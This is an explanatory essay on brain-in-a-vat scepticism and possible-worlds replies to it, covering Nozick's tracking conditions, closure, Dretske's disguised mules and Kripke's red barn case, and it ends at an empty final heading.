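# Brain-in-a-vat scepticism and the appeal to remote possible worlds

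## The sceptical argument and the idea of a close possible world

Scepticism about the external world is the view that nobody knows anything about the world around them. Its most familiar modern form starts from the brain in a vat, a brain that someone keeps alive outside its body while a computer feeds it the experiences of an ordinary life. If you were such a brain, everything would seem to you just as it does now. The sceptic infers that you cannot know you are not one, and therefore that you do not know you have hands, a home, or anything else such a brain would lack.

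Since the early 1980s several philosophers have answered this argument by appealing to possible worlds, the complete ways things could have been. On their accounts, a belief counts as knowledge when it matches the truth across situations close to the actual one. They hold that a world in which you are a brain in a vat is very different from the actual one, so the mistakes you would make there do not count against what you know here. Critics have objected that this reply fails, assumes what it ought to show, or does not address the sceptic's question. The two sides have argued mostly over short invented cases.

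### From Descartes' demon to the vat

The problem goes back to the first of René Descartes' *Meditations* (1641), in which Descartes set out to review everything he believed. According to the reconstruction in Stroud's *The Problem of the External World* (1984), he could not check his beliefs one at a time, because there is no end to them, so he examined their common sources, chiefly the senses. Ordinary mistakes did not worry him much. A square tower may look round from a distance, but that shows only that we can misjudge the shape of distant towers. Descartes therefore took the most favourable case he could find, his own situation as he sat writing in a dressing gown by a warm fire, with a sheet of paper in his hand. If he did not know even that he was there, no one could know anything about their surroundings through the senses. In the modern argument, your belief that you have hands plays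 the same role, because it is about as good a candidate for knowledge as any belief about the world.

Descartes' first ground for doubt was that he might be dreaming, but some philosophers object that dreams are less vivid and less coherent than waking life. His second was that an evil demon might be deceiving him, but the demon's powers are mysterious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* suggests that these weaknesses may be why philosophers now mostly use the brain in a vat, which a computer stimulates as the senses stimulate an ordinary brain.

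The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gives the classic description in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). An evil scientist removes your brain, places it in a vat of nutrients and connects the nerve endings to a computer. When you try to raise your hand, the computer sends back signals that make you see and feel the hand going up. The scientist can also erase your memory of the operation. Baumann (2019), in *Brains in Vats?*, points to two earlier versions, one in a 1974 book by the American philosopher Robert Nozick and the other in a 1966–7 piece by Jonathan Harrison. Harrison (2009), in *How Ludwig Became a Homunculus*, lists that piece under its original title, "A Philosopher's Nightmare or the Ghost not laid". In a 1981 version, Nozick put the victim in a tank near Alpha Centauri, with psychologists at the controls.

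Baumann argues that the operation, the missing body and the strange wiring don't matter to scepticism. A brain in a vat with the right connections to its surroundings could learn a good deal about them, and a person with a whole body could be as thoroughly deceived as any brain in a vat. Baumann concludes that sceptics should give up on vats, but one can accept that these details are inessential and still keep the example. The sceptic needs a situation in which your experience is as it is now but most of your beliefs about the world are false. Any such situation is a sceptical scenario, and the vat is a vivid example.

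In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged reprint from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, Nozick (1988) considers whether such a scenario is possible. He asks the reader to imagine a science fiction story in which someone has floated in a tank since birth, and psychologists take him out and try to convince him of what they have been doing. Nothing in the story is contradictory. Nozick adds that if a philosopher produced a proof that this could not happen, the psychologists could feed the same proof to the person in the tank, together with a feeling that it was cogent.

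### The argument in three lines

Black (2002), in *A Moorean Response to Brain-in-a-Vat Skepticism*, takes the standard statement of the argument from Keith DeRose. Put in the second person, it runs:

1. You do not know that you are not a brain in a vat.
2. If you know that you have hands, then you know that you are not a brain in a vat.
3. So you do not know that you have hands.

The sceptic can make the same argument about almost any other belief about the world, not just the belief that you have hands, and the general conclusion is that you know nothing about the world. Baumann points out that someone could attach a pair of hands to a brain in a vat, in which case having hands would be compatible with being envatted. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly avoids this problem by defining the brain as handless, and "brain in a vat" has that sense from here on.

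The usual support for the first line is that your experience would be the same either way, but an example in Thorpe (2018), *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, shows why that is not quite enough. Suppose that your laptop vanished a moment ago while you were looking out of the window, and that a freak reflection off the glass table now makes it look as if the laptop were still there. Your experience would be the same, yet you have good reason to think that this has not happened, because you know how unlikely such reflections are. The vat is harder to rule out by appeal to your other beliefs. If you had always been envatted, your beliefs about light and glass, and about what surgeons and computers can do, would also be false, so relying on them would assume that the sceptic is wrong. Thorpe is writing about justified belief, but the same reasoning makes the first line about knowledge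 attractive.

Support for the second line comes from closure, the principle that if you know p, and competently deduce q from p, you know q. Having hands obviously entails not being a handless brain in a vat. The name "closure" comes from mathematics, where a set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to members of the set always gives another member of the set.

A cruder version of the closure principle holds that if you know p, and p entails q, then you know q; but you may never have noticed the entailment. Another version adds that you must know that p entails q. As Alspector-Kelly observes, you might meet that condition and still not believe q, or believe it out of wishful thinking. John Hawthorne's 2004 formulation therefore requires that you come to believe q by competently deducing it from p, while knowing p throughout. There are further refinements, but philosophers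 seldom expect them to stop the sceptic. Nozick, who rejects closure, compares quibbling over its details to "a wasp attacking a steamroller".

The attraction of the principle is plain enough. Deduction is one of the ordinary ways in which people extend what they know, and if p is true, and q follows from it, then q has to be true as well. The sceptic simply runs the principle backwards. If knowing that you have hands would put you in a position to know that you are not envatted, and you do not know that you are not envatted, then you never knew about the hands. (There are sceptical arguments that do without closure, and start instead from the idea that your evidence favours neither hypothesis.)

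Thorpe distinguishes two kinds of sceptic. One will not let you claim any knowledge of the world until you have proved your right to it. The other starts by granting that you have such knowledge, then argues that you don't. The three-line argument suits the second kind of sceptic. It is troubling because most people find that they believe its premises.

### Three ways to respond

The conclusion follows from the premises, so there are few ways to respond. One is to accept the conclusion, and Stroud comes close to doing so. He holds that the question about our knowledge of the world, as philosophers mean it, has only one answer, which is that we can know nothing about the world.

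Another response is to deny closure, and with it the second line of the argument. Nozick did this, as did Fred Dretske, who began working on the subject about a decade earlier. They agree with the sceptic that you do not know you are not a brain in a vat, but hold that you still know you have hands.

The remaining choice is to deny the first line. The British philosopher G. E. Moore insisted that he knew he had hands, and many of his successors have kept closure and reversed the sceptic's inference. On this neo-Moorean reply, you know that you have hands, and having hands entails not being envatted, so you can know that you are not envatted. Black defends a version of the reply but admits that it leaves some explaining to do, since many people find it implausible that you could know you are not a brain in a vat. Reversing the inference does not explain how you could know this.

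On DeRose's contextualist view, the standards for knowledge rise and fall with the conversation, so the sceptic is right in some conversations and Moore is right in others. Black objects that contextualists disagree about how a sceptic raises the standards, and that the view concedes too much to the sceptic.

Putnam also rejected the first line, but his reasons concerned meaning, not which possibilities are close. He held that a word refers to a thing only if it is suitably causally connected to it. A brain that has always been in a vat has never had the right sort of contact with brains or vats, so its words "brain" and "vat" do not refer to them; they may refer to features of its computer-generated experience. Putnam argued that the sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is therefore false when such a brain thinks it, and that it is also false when you think it if you are not envatted. This would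 show that you have not always been a brain in a vat. The usual reply is that the scientist might have taken your brain only last night. In that case your words still mean what they meant yesterday, because you learned them in the normal way, and your belief that you have hands is false. Thorpe lists eight authors who made this point between 1982 and 1999, and reports that it has led most epistemologists to leave Putnam's argument alone. Thorpe thinks they gave up too soon, because a person envatted only last night keeps many true beliefs about the world, including beliefs about what surgeons can do, and you may use those beliefs to argue that nobody envatted you last night. The sceptic would then be left with lifelong envatment, the case to which Putnam's argument applies. All this depends on the argument being sound, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*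 describes it as far from clear what the argument proves.

### Possible worlds and "would"

Defenders of the reply from closeness accept that you could have been a brain in a vat, and that you would then have been wrong about nearly everything. But they deny that this possibility affects what you know now in the way the sceptic supposes. Their reason depends on how sentences containing "would" work.

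A possible world is a complete way things could have been. In one possible world, you wore a different shirt today and everything else is as close as possible to how it actually is. In another, there has never been life on Earth. The actual world is the way things are. Philosophers disagree about what possible worlds are, and David Lewis thought they exist just as ours does, but the debate about scepticism can go ahead without settling that.

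The claim "If you had not switched the kettle on, the water would be cold" can be true even though there are possible worlds in which you leave the kettle off and the water is hot anyway, because someone has boiled it in a pan or lightning has struck the kitchen. Its truth depends on how things would have gone if you had left the kettle off and as little else as possible had been different.

Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and Lewis in 1973 turned this thought into a theory. In its usual form it reads as follows:

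> "If p were false, q would be true" is true just when q is true in all the closest worlds in which p is false.

In *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, Kment calls the closest-world account the received view. He explains that philosophers usually take the closeness of two worlds to depend on their similarity in various respects, each with its own weight. Philosophers disagree about which respects carry the most weight. Nozick uses the possible-worlds reading to make his points clear, without committing himself to any one version of it.

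A "would" conditional is much weaker than an entailment. If p's being false entailed that you did not believe p, there would be no possible world in which p was false and you believed it. The conditional "if p were false, you would not believe p" can be true even if there are such worlds, provided they are not among the closest in which p is false. Nozick begins his reply to the sceptic with this point. The sceptic has described a possible situation in which you falsely believe that you have hands, but it does not follow that you would be in that situation if you had no hands.

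Some philosophers look beyond the closest worlds to others that are close enough to matter. Black agrees with them, and cites a case from Alvin Goldman. Sue has many thermometers in her medicine cabinet. All but one are defective, and she cannot tell them apart. By luck she picks the good one, takes her son's temperature, and correctly reads it as normal. In the closest worlds in which he has a fever, she still uses the good thermometer and it shows the fever, so she would not believe that his temperature was normal if it were not. Yet it seems wrong to say that she knows it is normal, because she could so easily have picked one of the defective thermometers.

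Two conditions on knowledge have come out of this way of thinking:

- **Sensitivity.** Your belief that p is sensitive if, were p false, you would not believe p.
- **Safety.** Your belief that p is safe if in all (or nearly all) close worlds where you hold it, it is true.

The tests for sensitivity and safety both consider only worlds in which you form the belief by the same method. To test for sensitivity, you consider the nearest worlds in which p is false, however remote they are. To test for safety, you look for mistakes in worlds close to the actual one. A tracking account of knowledge holds that knowledge requires sensitivity, safety or some similar link to the truth across possible worlds.

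### A model with four worlds

The effect of distance is easier to see in a toy model with four worlds, each ranked by its distance from the actual one.

| World | Distance | Your situation | Do you have hands? | Do you believe you have hands? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | The actual world, with hands and normal sight | Yes | Yes |
| C | 1 | A trivial variation on A, such as a different shirt | Yes | Yes |
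| B | 2 | An accident has cost you your hands, and you can see that it has | No | No |
| V | 9 | You have always been envatted | No | Yes |

"Close" means within 3, so A, C and B are close and V is remote. The numbers are illustrative ranks rather than measurements. They show only the order of the worlds and which ones are close, so placing V at 90 would make no difference. The table is also based on the assumption, shared by most writers on tracking, that the brain in V falsely believes it has hands, which Putnam would have disputed.

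You lack hands in both B and V. The sentence "if you had no hands, you would notice" is true because B is the closer of the two and you notice there, even though you would notice nothing in V. To show that the sentence is false, the sceptic would have to show that V is at least as close as B.

By contrast, the sentence "if you were envatted, you would notice" is false however close or remote V is. V is the only world in the model in which you are envatted, so it is the closest such world, and in V you notice nothing.

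The distances in the model are all measured from A, on the assumption that A is the actual world. If V were actual, they would have to be measured from V.

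## Having hands and not being envatted: Nozick's tracking test

In the four-world model, the sentence "if you had no hands, you would notice" is true, and the sentence "if you were envatted, you would notice" is false. This difference matters to the sceptic's argument only if knowledge depends on sentences of this kind. In *Philosophical Explanations*, Nozick argued that it does. He wanted to find out what turns a true belief into knowledge, and his answer was that you know that p if and only if:

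1. p is true.
2. You believe that p.
3. If p were false, you would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, you would believe that p.

Condition 3 is sensitivity. When a true belief meets conditions 3 and 4, Nozick says that it "tracks" the truth, which is where tracking accounts get their name. (The method here is going by your experience, which you do in all four worlds.)

### What the third and fourth conditions add

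Condition 3 deals with beliefs that are true by luck. Edward Gettier had shown that a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge, and Nozick uses a case of that sort. You have plenty of evidence that one of the two people in your office owns a Ford, so you believe that someone in the office owns a Ford. That person does not own one, but the other, a stranger to you, does. Your belief is true and well supported, but it is not knowledge. If nobody in the office had owned a Ford, that would have been because the stranger didn't own one, and you would still have believed that someone did.

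Nozick adds condition 4 to handle a case in which a man really is floating in a tank, and the operators stimulate his brain so that he believes he is. His belief is true and meets condition 3, because if he were not in the tank nobody would be giving him the belief. But he does not know that he is in a tank. The operators could have given him a different belief, or none on the subject, and then he would have been in the tank without believing it. Nozick treats a case of Gilbert Harman's in the same way. Someone kills a dictator, and the newspapers report it in their first editions. Later, all the country's media falsely deny it. One reader misses the denials and goes on believing the truth, but she would have stopped believing it if she had heard them, so it seems wrong to say that she knows.

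Nozick takes condition 4 to cover the actual world and other close worlds in which p is true. He needs this wider reading because, on the usual closest-world theory, only the closest world in which p is true would matter. When p is true, that is the actual world, so every true belief would meet the condition automatically.

Several philosophers had proposed similar accounts before Nozick. In 1971 Dretske held that to know something on the basis of a reason, you need a conclusive reason, one that would not hold if the thing were false. Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, counts Dretske's 1970 and 1971 papers as an earlier account of much the same kind. L. S. Carrier also used condition 3 in 1971, and in 1973 David Armstrong required a lawlike connection between the belief and the fact. In "Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge" (1976), Goldman connected knowing with being able to tell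 the actual situation apart from the relevant alternatives.

Nozick, who credits all four, points out that Goldman did not use "would" conditionals to say which alternatives are relevant. Under condition 3, an alternative is relevant to your belief that p if it would or might be true if p were false. Suppose you are driving through the countryside and see a barn. If the district is full of papier-mâché barns, what you saw might have been one of those if it had not been a real barn, and you would still have believed it was real. If the only papier-mâché barns are in another country, you can ignore them.

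### The test on the four worlds

Here are the four conditions applied to your two beliefs in the model, with A as the actual world:

| Condition | "I have hands" | "I am not envatted" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is it true in A? | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Do you believe it in A? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. In the closest world where it is false, do you not believe it? | Yes. The closest is B, where you can see that your hands are gone | No. The closest is V, where you still believe it |
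| 4. In the close worlds where it is true, do you believe it? | Yes, in A and C | Yes, in A, C and B |

So you know that you have hands, but you do not know that you are not envatted. The two beliefs get different results only on condition 3. We test that condition in B for the belief that you have hands, but in V for the belief that you are not envatted, because the second belief is true in B and false only in V.

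Whether the vat possibility is too remote to matter therefore depends on which belief we are testing. It does not count against your belief that you have hands, because if you had lacked hands, the reason would have been something less strange than being in a vat. It does count against your belief that you are not envatted, since that belief could be false only if you were in a vat.

According to Nozick, a sceptical scenario that would not obtain if p were false cannot show that your belief that p is insensitive. When p is "I have hands", this condition rules out the vat scenario, because you would not be envatted if you had no hands. When p is "I am not envatted", the condition becomes "if you were envatted, you would not be envatted", which is false however the possible worlds are ranked.

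The test must look to the *closest* worlds in which a belief is false, even if those worlds are remote, as in the formulation that Zhao (2025) uses. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) paraphrases condition 3 as a claim about what you believe in close worlds where p is not true. Taken literally, that wording would reverse the verdict on your belief that you are not envatted. The model has no close world in which you are envatted, so it has none in which you wrongly believe that you are not, and the belief would pass by default.

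Nozick's own example compares two beliefs he held while writing. The first was that he was awake and sitting on a chair in Jerusalem. The second was that he was not floating in a tank on Alpha Centauri while someone stimulated his brain to make him believe he was sitting on that chair. If the first belief had been false, he would have been standing, lying down or perhaps asleep, in Jerusalem or a town nearby, and he would not have believed that he was sitting there. If the second had been false, he would have been in the tank and would still have believed that he was in Jerusalem.

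The same structure appears in cases that don't involve vats. Being born in a certain city entails being born on Earth. If you had not been born in that city, you would probably have been born in another one. If you had not been born on Earth, your life would have been very different, and there is no reason to expect you to have the same beliefs in both cases. In general, when p entails q but q does not entail p, q is false in only some of the worlds in which p is false. The worlds in which q is false may include none of the nearby ones in which you would have noticed your mistake.

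### What Nozick concedes and what he keeps

Nozick agrees with the sceptic that you do not know you are not a brain in a vat, for the usual reason that you would think you were not envatted even if you were. He regards this as a virtue of his account, and says that attempts to claim such knowledge strike people as bad faith. He does not think the sceptic's point is trivial, since most people, before they met the argument, would have said confidently that they knew they were not in a tank. Agreeing with the sceptic is a large concession, because it means that, on his account, you do not know that you are not living in a world where almost all your beliefs are false.

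On Nozick's account, you still know about the things around you. For example, you are reading a page, and you believe that you are. If you weren't, you would not believe it, and if you were, you would. Nozick can preserve this knowledge only by rejecting closure, which many philosophers refuse to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* explains that rejecting closure lets him accept two claims that both seem true but had seemed incompatible: that you know you have hands, and that you do not know you are not envatted.

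Nozick also argues that the sceptic is in no position to insist on closure. To show that you do not know you are outside the tank, the sceptic points out that you would believe the same thing if you were in it. This assumes that knowledge requires a belief to vary with the facts. But, as the Jerusalem example shows, a belief that p can vary with the facts when a belief in something p entails does not. The requirement the sceptic uses to support the first premise therefore undermines the second, which is closure. This is a good objection to a sceptic who defends the first premise in that way, but not to one who says only that your evidence fits both hypotheses equally well.

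Nozick uses the account to explain why David Hume's sceptical doubts faded in company. Hume reported that after dinner, a game of backgammon and a few hours with friends, his speculations seemed so cold and strained that he could not bring himself to return to them. On Nozick's view, a sceptic at dinner is tracking facts about the meal and the company, and finds it hard to believe that he does not know those facts. His doubt returns when he considers the one kind of fact he does not track, that no sceptical scenario obtains. This explanation requires people to be sensitive to whether they are tracking a fact, even if they have never heard of tracking.

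### Propositions that are harder to test

Some propositions, such as "There are physical objects", are harder to test because it is unclear what would be the case if they were false. Dretske (2014), in *The Case against Closure*, puts this one in the same class as the proposition that you are not a brain in a vat. You can find out whether there are cookies in a jar by looking, but you can't find out that way that there is a world independent of anyone's mind, since hallucinatory cookies could look just the same. Dretske calls the existence of such a world a "heavyweight" consequence of there being cookies in the jar, and holds that you can know the cookies are there without knowing such consequences.

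Sensitivity does not clearly support this grouping. None of the four worlds in the model makes "there are physical objects" false, because even V contains a brain, a vat and a computer. To run the test, you have to add further worlds, such as an empty one and one that has no physical objects but does have minds with experiences like yours. Your belief is sensitive if the empty world is closer, because you do not exist there and so believe nothing, but insensitive if the world of minds is closer. Nozick's conditions do not settle which is closer.

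Alspector-Kelly reports Hawthorne's observation that if there were no physical objects in the jar, there would be no cookies in it, and it would not look to you as though there were. "There are physical objects in the jar" therefore passes the tracking test, and it entails the more general claim that there are physical objects.

"I am not mistaken in believing I have hands" has two readings, and the belief it expresses passes Nozick's test on only one of them. On the first reading, it means that you believe you have hands and are right. The closest world in which that is false is B, where you have no hands and know it. There you would not believe that you were right to think you had hands, so the belief passes. On the second reading, it means only that you do not falsely believe you have hands. That is true in B, because there you do not believe you have hands. It is false only where you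 have no hands but think you do, which in the model means V. In V you would still believe that you were not mistaken, so the belief fails.

Melchior (2015), in *The heterogeneity problem for sensitivity accounts*, objects that these verdicts are the wrong way round. "I believe that I have hands, and I do" entails the weaker claim "I do not falsely believe that I have hands". If you can know the stronger claim, you ought to be able to know the weaker one. The failure would arise even without vats, because in any world where you falsely believe that you have hands, near or far, you still believe that you have them and will presumably think that you are not mistaken. Jonathan Vogel raised the problem in 2000 with the example of a man called Omar who has new shoes. If you know that he has them, surely you can also know that you do not falsely believe he has. Condition 3 seems to rule this out,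 and the same goes for any other belief you have.

*In Defense of Sensitivity* gives an even more awkward example, your belief that you are not an intelligent dog who is always incorrectly thinking that it has hands. If you were such a dog, you would still believe that you weren't, so the belief is insensitive. Yet DeRose thinks we judge that we do know this. Nozick explained the feeling that you don't know you are outside the vat by saying that the belief is insensitive. The belief about the dog is insensitive in the same way but doesn't produce that feeling, so insensitivity cannot be the whole explanation. DeRose responded by replacing sensitivity with a weaker condition that allows you to know you are not the dog.

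Becker, in *Dretskean Sensitivity and Higher-Level Knowledge*, tries to solve the problem about Omar's shoes by following Dretske in testing reasons instead of beliefs. Suppose your reason for thinking that you are not wrong about the shoes is that Omar is neither lying nor mistaken. If you were wrong, Omar would be lying or mistaken, so this reason would not hold, even though you would still accept it. You must also know that the reason is true, and for that you need a further reason, such as Omar's trustworthiness, which rests on your past experience of him. Each reason must be one that would not hold if what it directly supports were false. This test might let in too much, since "I have hands" would be false if you were a handless brain in a vat, and so might look like a good reason for thinking that you are not one. Becker is aware that this may sound too much like Moore, and so asks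 for a reason that goes beyond the original belief.

Whether the belief "my experience is not fed to me by a computer" passes the test depends on which other worlds the model includes. In the four-world model, a computer feeds you your experience only in V, where you would not realise it, so the belief fails. The result may change if the model also includes a world at distance 2 in which you have put on a virtual-reality headset. In that world a computer supplies what you see and hear, and you know this because you remember putting the headset on. If supplying sights and sounds is enough to make the proposition false, the headset world is the closest world in which it is false, and the belief passes.

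The sceptic can restore the original verdict by changing the proposition to "no computer is feeding me my experience without my being able to tell". A headset you know about does not make that false, so the test goes back to V and the belief fails. You would then know that no computer is feeding you your experience, but not that no computer is doing so undetectably. As Nozick says, the sceptic chooses scenarios that you would still believe did not hold if they did. Your belief that such a scenario does not hold will therefore fail condition 3, however far-fetched the scenario is.

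### Ordinary beliefs that pass and fail

The account does best with things in plain view. If there were no page in front of you, or no cookies in the jar, you would see something else. It also allows many simple inferences from what you see. The book chapter *Conclusive Reasons*, which shares its title with Dretske's 1971 paper, compares "I have a hand" with "I am not a handless brain in a vat", both of which follow from "I have hands". If you had no hand, you would not have your present experience, so that experience is a conclusive reason for believing that you have one. It is not a conclusive reason for believing that you are not a handless brain in a vat, because if you were, you would have the same experience.

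On Nozick's account, you can know something without understanding how your belief tracks the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of knowing that your toes are curled. You can know this by proprioception, the sense of how your body is arranged, even if you have never heard of proprioception.

Beliefs about things out of sight fail the test much more easily. Alspector-Kelly gives an example from a 1987 paper by Vogel. You left a glass of lemonade with ice cubes on the patio four hours ago, in 95-degree heat (35°C), and you believe that the ice has melted. If it hadn't, someone would have had to put the glass in the fridge without telling you. You would still remember leaving it outside and still believe that the ice had melted. Your belief is therefore insensitive, although most people would say that you know the ice has melted.

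Dretske's version has the same problem. In a case from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you believe at noon on Tuesday that Jones is the chair of your department. You remember the appointment, and the department's website lists Jones as chair. Five minutes later, lightning kills Jones. If the lightning had struck ten minutes earlier, Jones would not have been chair at noon, but you would have had the same evidence. So on Dretske's version, it seems you did not know at noon that Jones was the chair, even though you were right.

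Defenders of sensitivity could accept these results and say that you do not know about the ice or about Jones until you check. Some people may find that plausible about Jones, but it is harder to believe about the ice. Many ordinary beliefs are like the one about the ice, because they depend on memory and on how things usually go. If defenders deny that any of these beliefs are knowledge, they have much less ordinary knowledge left to defend against the sceptic.

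Testing your reason instead of your belief helps in some cases. Suppose you know that your mother is not the assassin because she was with you during the assassination. If she had been the assassin, you would still have thought her innocent, since you could never believe such a thing of her, so your belief fails condition 3 as first stated. But your reason passes Dretske's test, because she would not have been with you if she had been the assassin.

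## The disguised mules and the red barn: what follows if closure fails

The best-known case against closure comes from Dretske's *Epistemic Operators* (1970). You take your son to the zoo and see several striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras". When he asks what they are, you tell him they are zebras. You are right, and most people would say that you know it. But if the animals are zebras, they are not mules that the zoo authorities have cleverly disguised to look like zebras. Do you know that they are not disguised mules?

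Dretske thought that you do not know that the animals in the zebra pen are not disguised mules. Your evidence that they are zebras is mainly how they look, and disguised mules would look the same. You have not asked the staff or examined the animals closely. Dretske accepts that zoos are very unlikely to play such tricks, but he denies that this is enough for you to know that this zoo has not done so. On his view, then, you know that the animals are zebras and that zebras are not disguised mules, but you do not know that these animals are not disguised mules.

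The case has the same structure as the one about hands and vats. If the animals were not zebras, the pen would hold camels or tigers and you would notice, but you would not notice if they were disguised mules. You could find out whether they are mules by washing one or testing its DNA, whereas no test would settle whether you are envatted, because the computer could supply the experience of any result. Alspector-Kelly calls the vat a wholesale hypothesis, because it threatens nearly all your beliefs about the world at once, and calls the disguised mules a piecemeal one. A sceptic who relied on piecemeal hypotheses would need a new one for each belief, such as a white wall under red light for your belief that the wall is red.

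### Whether the evidence carries over

Dretske argues that closure fails because your evidence that the animals are zebras does not count against their being disguised mules. Peter Klein and Steven Luper have replied that it doesn't need to. If you infer that the animals are not disguised mules, you base that belief on their being zebras, but you base your belief that they are zebras on something else. Closure does not require the same evidence to support both beliefs directly.

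Still, it seems wrong that you could find out that the animals are not disguised mules just by drawing this inference. Many philosophers therefore distinguish closure from transmission, the principle that you can come to know something by deducing it from what you know. Transmission could fail at the zoo while closure held, if you already knew in some other way that the animals were not disguised mules.

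Probability gives some support to this idea. Suppose that before you look, there is a 90 per cent chance that the pen holds zebras, a 0.1 per cent chance that it holds disguised mules, and a 9.9 per cent chance that it holds something that looks quite different. You look and see what appear to be zebras. That rules out the animals that look different, so the probability of zebras rises to about 99.89 per cent. The probability that the animals are not disguised mules falls slightly, from 99.9 to about 99.89 per cent, so looking has given you no evidence against a disguise. But "not disguised mules" was already more probable before you looked than "zebras" is now. If "zebras" is now probable enough to know, then "not disguised mules" was probable enough before you looked, and you didn't need to infer it from "zebras".

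Dretske would not accept this, because he holds that you cannot know there is no trick just because a trick would be implausible. But the claim that the animals are zebras is no more probable than the claim that they are not disguised mules, so it is hard to see why you should know the first and not the second. A tracking theorist can answer that knowledge depends on whether a belief varies with the facts, not on how probable it is. That answer relies on the tracking account, so it gives no independent reason to accept what the account implies about closure.

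The probabilistic reply is harder to apply to the vat, which also puts your background knowledge in doubt. Crispin Wright's diagnosis does not depend on such knowledge. According to McBride's *Immediate Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge* (2013), Wright holds that your experience of hands supports "I have hands" only if it is independently reasonable for you to accept that there is an external world. You therefore cannot get your first reason to believe in an external world by inferring its existence from your hands. Wright suggests that you may be entitled to accept that it exists without evidence. If the same is true of the belief that you are not in a vat, inferring it from your hands is a poor way to learn it, but closure might still hold. The sceptic will ask what gives you the entitlement.

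### Knowing and explaining

Dretske admitted that examples alone could not establish his view, because it is so counterintuitive that people would dispute them. He therefore compared "you know that" with other phrases that can be put in front of a sentence. If "it is true that" applies to a sentence, it also applies to everything the sentence entails. "It is strange that" need not. It is strange that tomatoes are growing in your apple tree, but not that physical objects are growing there. Dretske placed "you know that" between these extremes, together with phrases about explanation.

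In one of Dretske's examples, he paints his pink living-room walls green because pink clashes with his old green couch. It follows that he did not paint them white and shine green lights on them, but the clash does not explain this, since white walls under green light would also have matched the couch. In Dretske's view, explanation and knowledge both work only against a limited set of alternatives. You know that the animals are zebras as opposed to camels or tigers, but the sceptic introduces an alternative outside that set.

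Dretske called this a weak form of argument. People expect to gain knowledge by deduction, but they do not expect to explain new facts by deducing them from facts they have already explained, so knowledge may well differ from explanation on this point. Another of his comparisons is closer to Nozick's account. It can be true that a wall would not look green to you if it were not green, but false that it would not look green to you if it were white and lit by green light. If knowledge requires this kind of link between evidence and fact, closure fails, but defenders of the tracking account have to show that knowledge does require it.

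One can also limit the alternatives without giving up closure. Stine (1976) held that in a reputable zoo, under normal circumstances, a disguise is not a relevant hypothesis, so you can know that the animal is a zebra without checking for one. One could add that the hypothesis stays irrelevant when you conclude that the animal is not a disguised mule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle*, Dretske gets a different result because he treats a proposition's falsity as relevant to whether you know it, however remote that possibility is. You can think that knowledge involves ruling out relevant alternatives without accepting that rule.

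### A red barn among fakes

In a 2011 paper, Saul Kripke raised a more damaging case against Nozick, adapted from the fake barns in Goldman (1976). You are driving through a district full of fake barns that look real from the road. None of the fakes is red, but you don't know any of this. You stop in front of a real red barn, believe that it is a red barn, and deduce that it is a barn.

Your belief that you are looking at a red barn is sensitive, so it meets Nozick's condition 3: if there had been no red barn in front of you, there would have been a barn or a fake of some other colour, and you would not have believed that you were looking at a red barn. Your belief that you are looking at a barn is insensitive, because if there had been no barn in front of you, there would have been a fake one, perhaps blue, and you would have taken it for a barn. So Nozick's conditions, applied without regard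 to methods, imply that you know it is a red barn but do not know it is a barn.

The red barn case is worse than the zoo case. Many people who hear about the disguised mules already doubt that they could rule them out, so Dretske's verdict that the zoo visitor doesn't know the animals aren't disguised mules has some appeal of its own. The step from "red barn" to "barn" only drops an adjective and involves no sceptical scenario. Baumann, in *Nozick's defense of closure*, considers such cases much more threatening than vat cases. In vat cases, the alternatives to giving up closure have drawbacks too, whereas giving up the step from "red barn" to "barn" does not help answer a sceptic.

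Dretske called the result "an embarrassment" for Nozick and thought his own version avoided it. He tests your reason for the belief, which is that you seem to see a red barn. You would not have that reason if there were no barn there, because the fakes are other colours, so you know both that there is a red barn and that there is a barn. Nozick can say something similar by appealing to methods. You inferred that there is a barn from your belief that there is a red barn, and you would not have made that inference if you had been looking at a blue fake.

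Baumann replies that there is no principled way to decide which description of your method is right. A defender of Nozick can say that you inferred "barn" from "red barn", and a critic can say that you went by the look of barn-shaped buildings. This is the generality problem, and Baumann doubts that it has a solution. Alspector-Kelly objects instead that the appeal to methods rescues closure "in the wrong direction". In Goldman's original case, most philosophers judge that the driver does not know he is looking at a barn. Adding that none of the fakes is red, which he does not know, does not seem to give him the knowledge he lacked. On this view, he knows neither that it is a barn nor that it is a red barn.

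People have different intuitions about the case, but they tend to judge the two beliefs alike. A sensitivity test that doesn't account for how beliefs are formed gives different results for the two, which suggests that the problem is with the test and not the deduction.

### An abominable conjunction

If closure fails where Nozick and Dretske say it does, you could truthfully say that you know you have hands but do not know that you are not a handless brain in a vat. In "Solving the Skeptical Problem" (1995), DeRose called such a statement an "abominable conjunction". The zoo case produces one that may be even worse: you know that the animal is not a mule, but you do not know that it is not a cleverly disguised mule.

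According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske agreed that such statements sound absurd but held that they are true. He compared them with calling a warehouse empty. A warehouse can count as empty even if there is dust in it, but it sounds strange to say that it is empty and contains lots of dust and gas molecules. Hawthorne objected that the rules of polite or helpful conversation might explain why people don't *say* something true, but not why they believe the opposite. A man whose wife is his best friend would mislead people by introducing her only as his best friend, but he does not come to believe that she isn't his best friend.

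Alspector-Kelly offers a better defence. He argues that the oddity comes from talking about yourself. If you claim to know that you have hands, you commit yourself to not being a brain in a vat, and it is odd to commit yourself to something while adding that you do not know it. The oddity may disappear when you talk about someone else. Alspector-Kelly and his wife see from a posted schedule that their train leaves in half an hour. While she buys coffee, he asks the ticket agent whether the schedule has changed, and learns that it hasn't. He would say that his wife knows when the train leaves, but not that she knows the schedule hasn't changed, since only he checked.

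This weakens DeRose's charge. But it does not help with the barn case, because "she knows that it's a red barn, but she doesn't know that it's a barn" sounds as bad about someone else as about yourself.

### DeRose's widening circle

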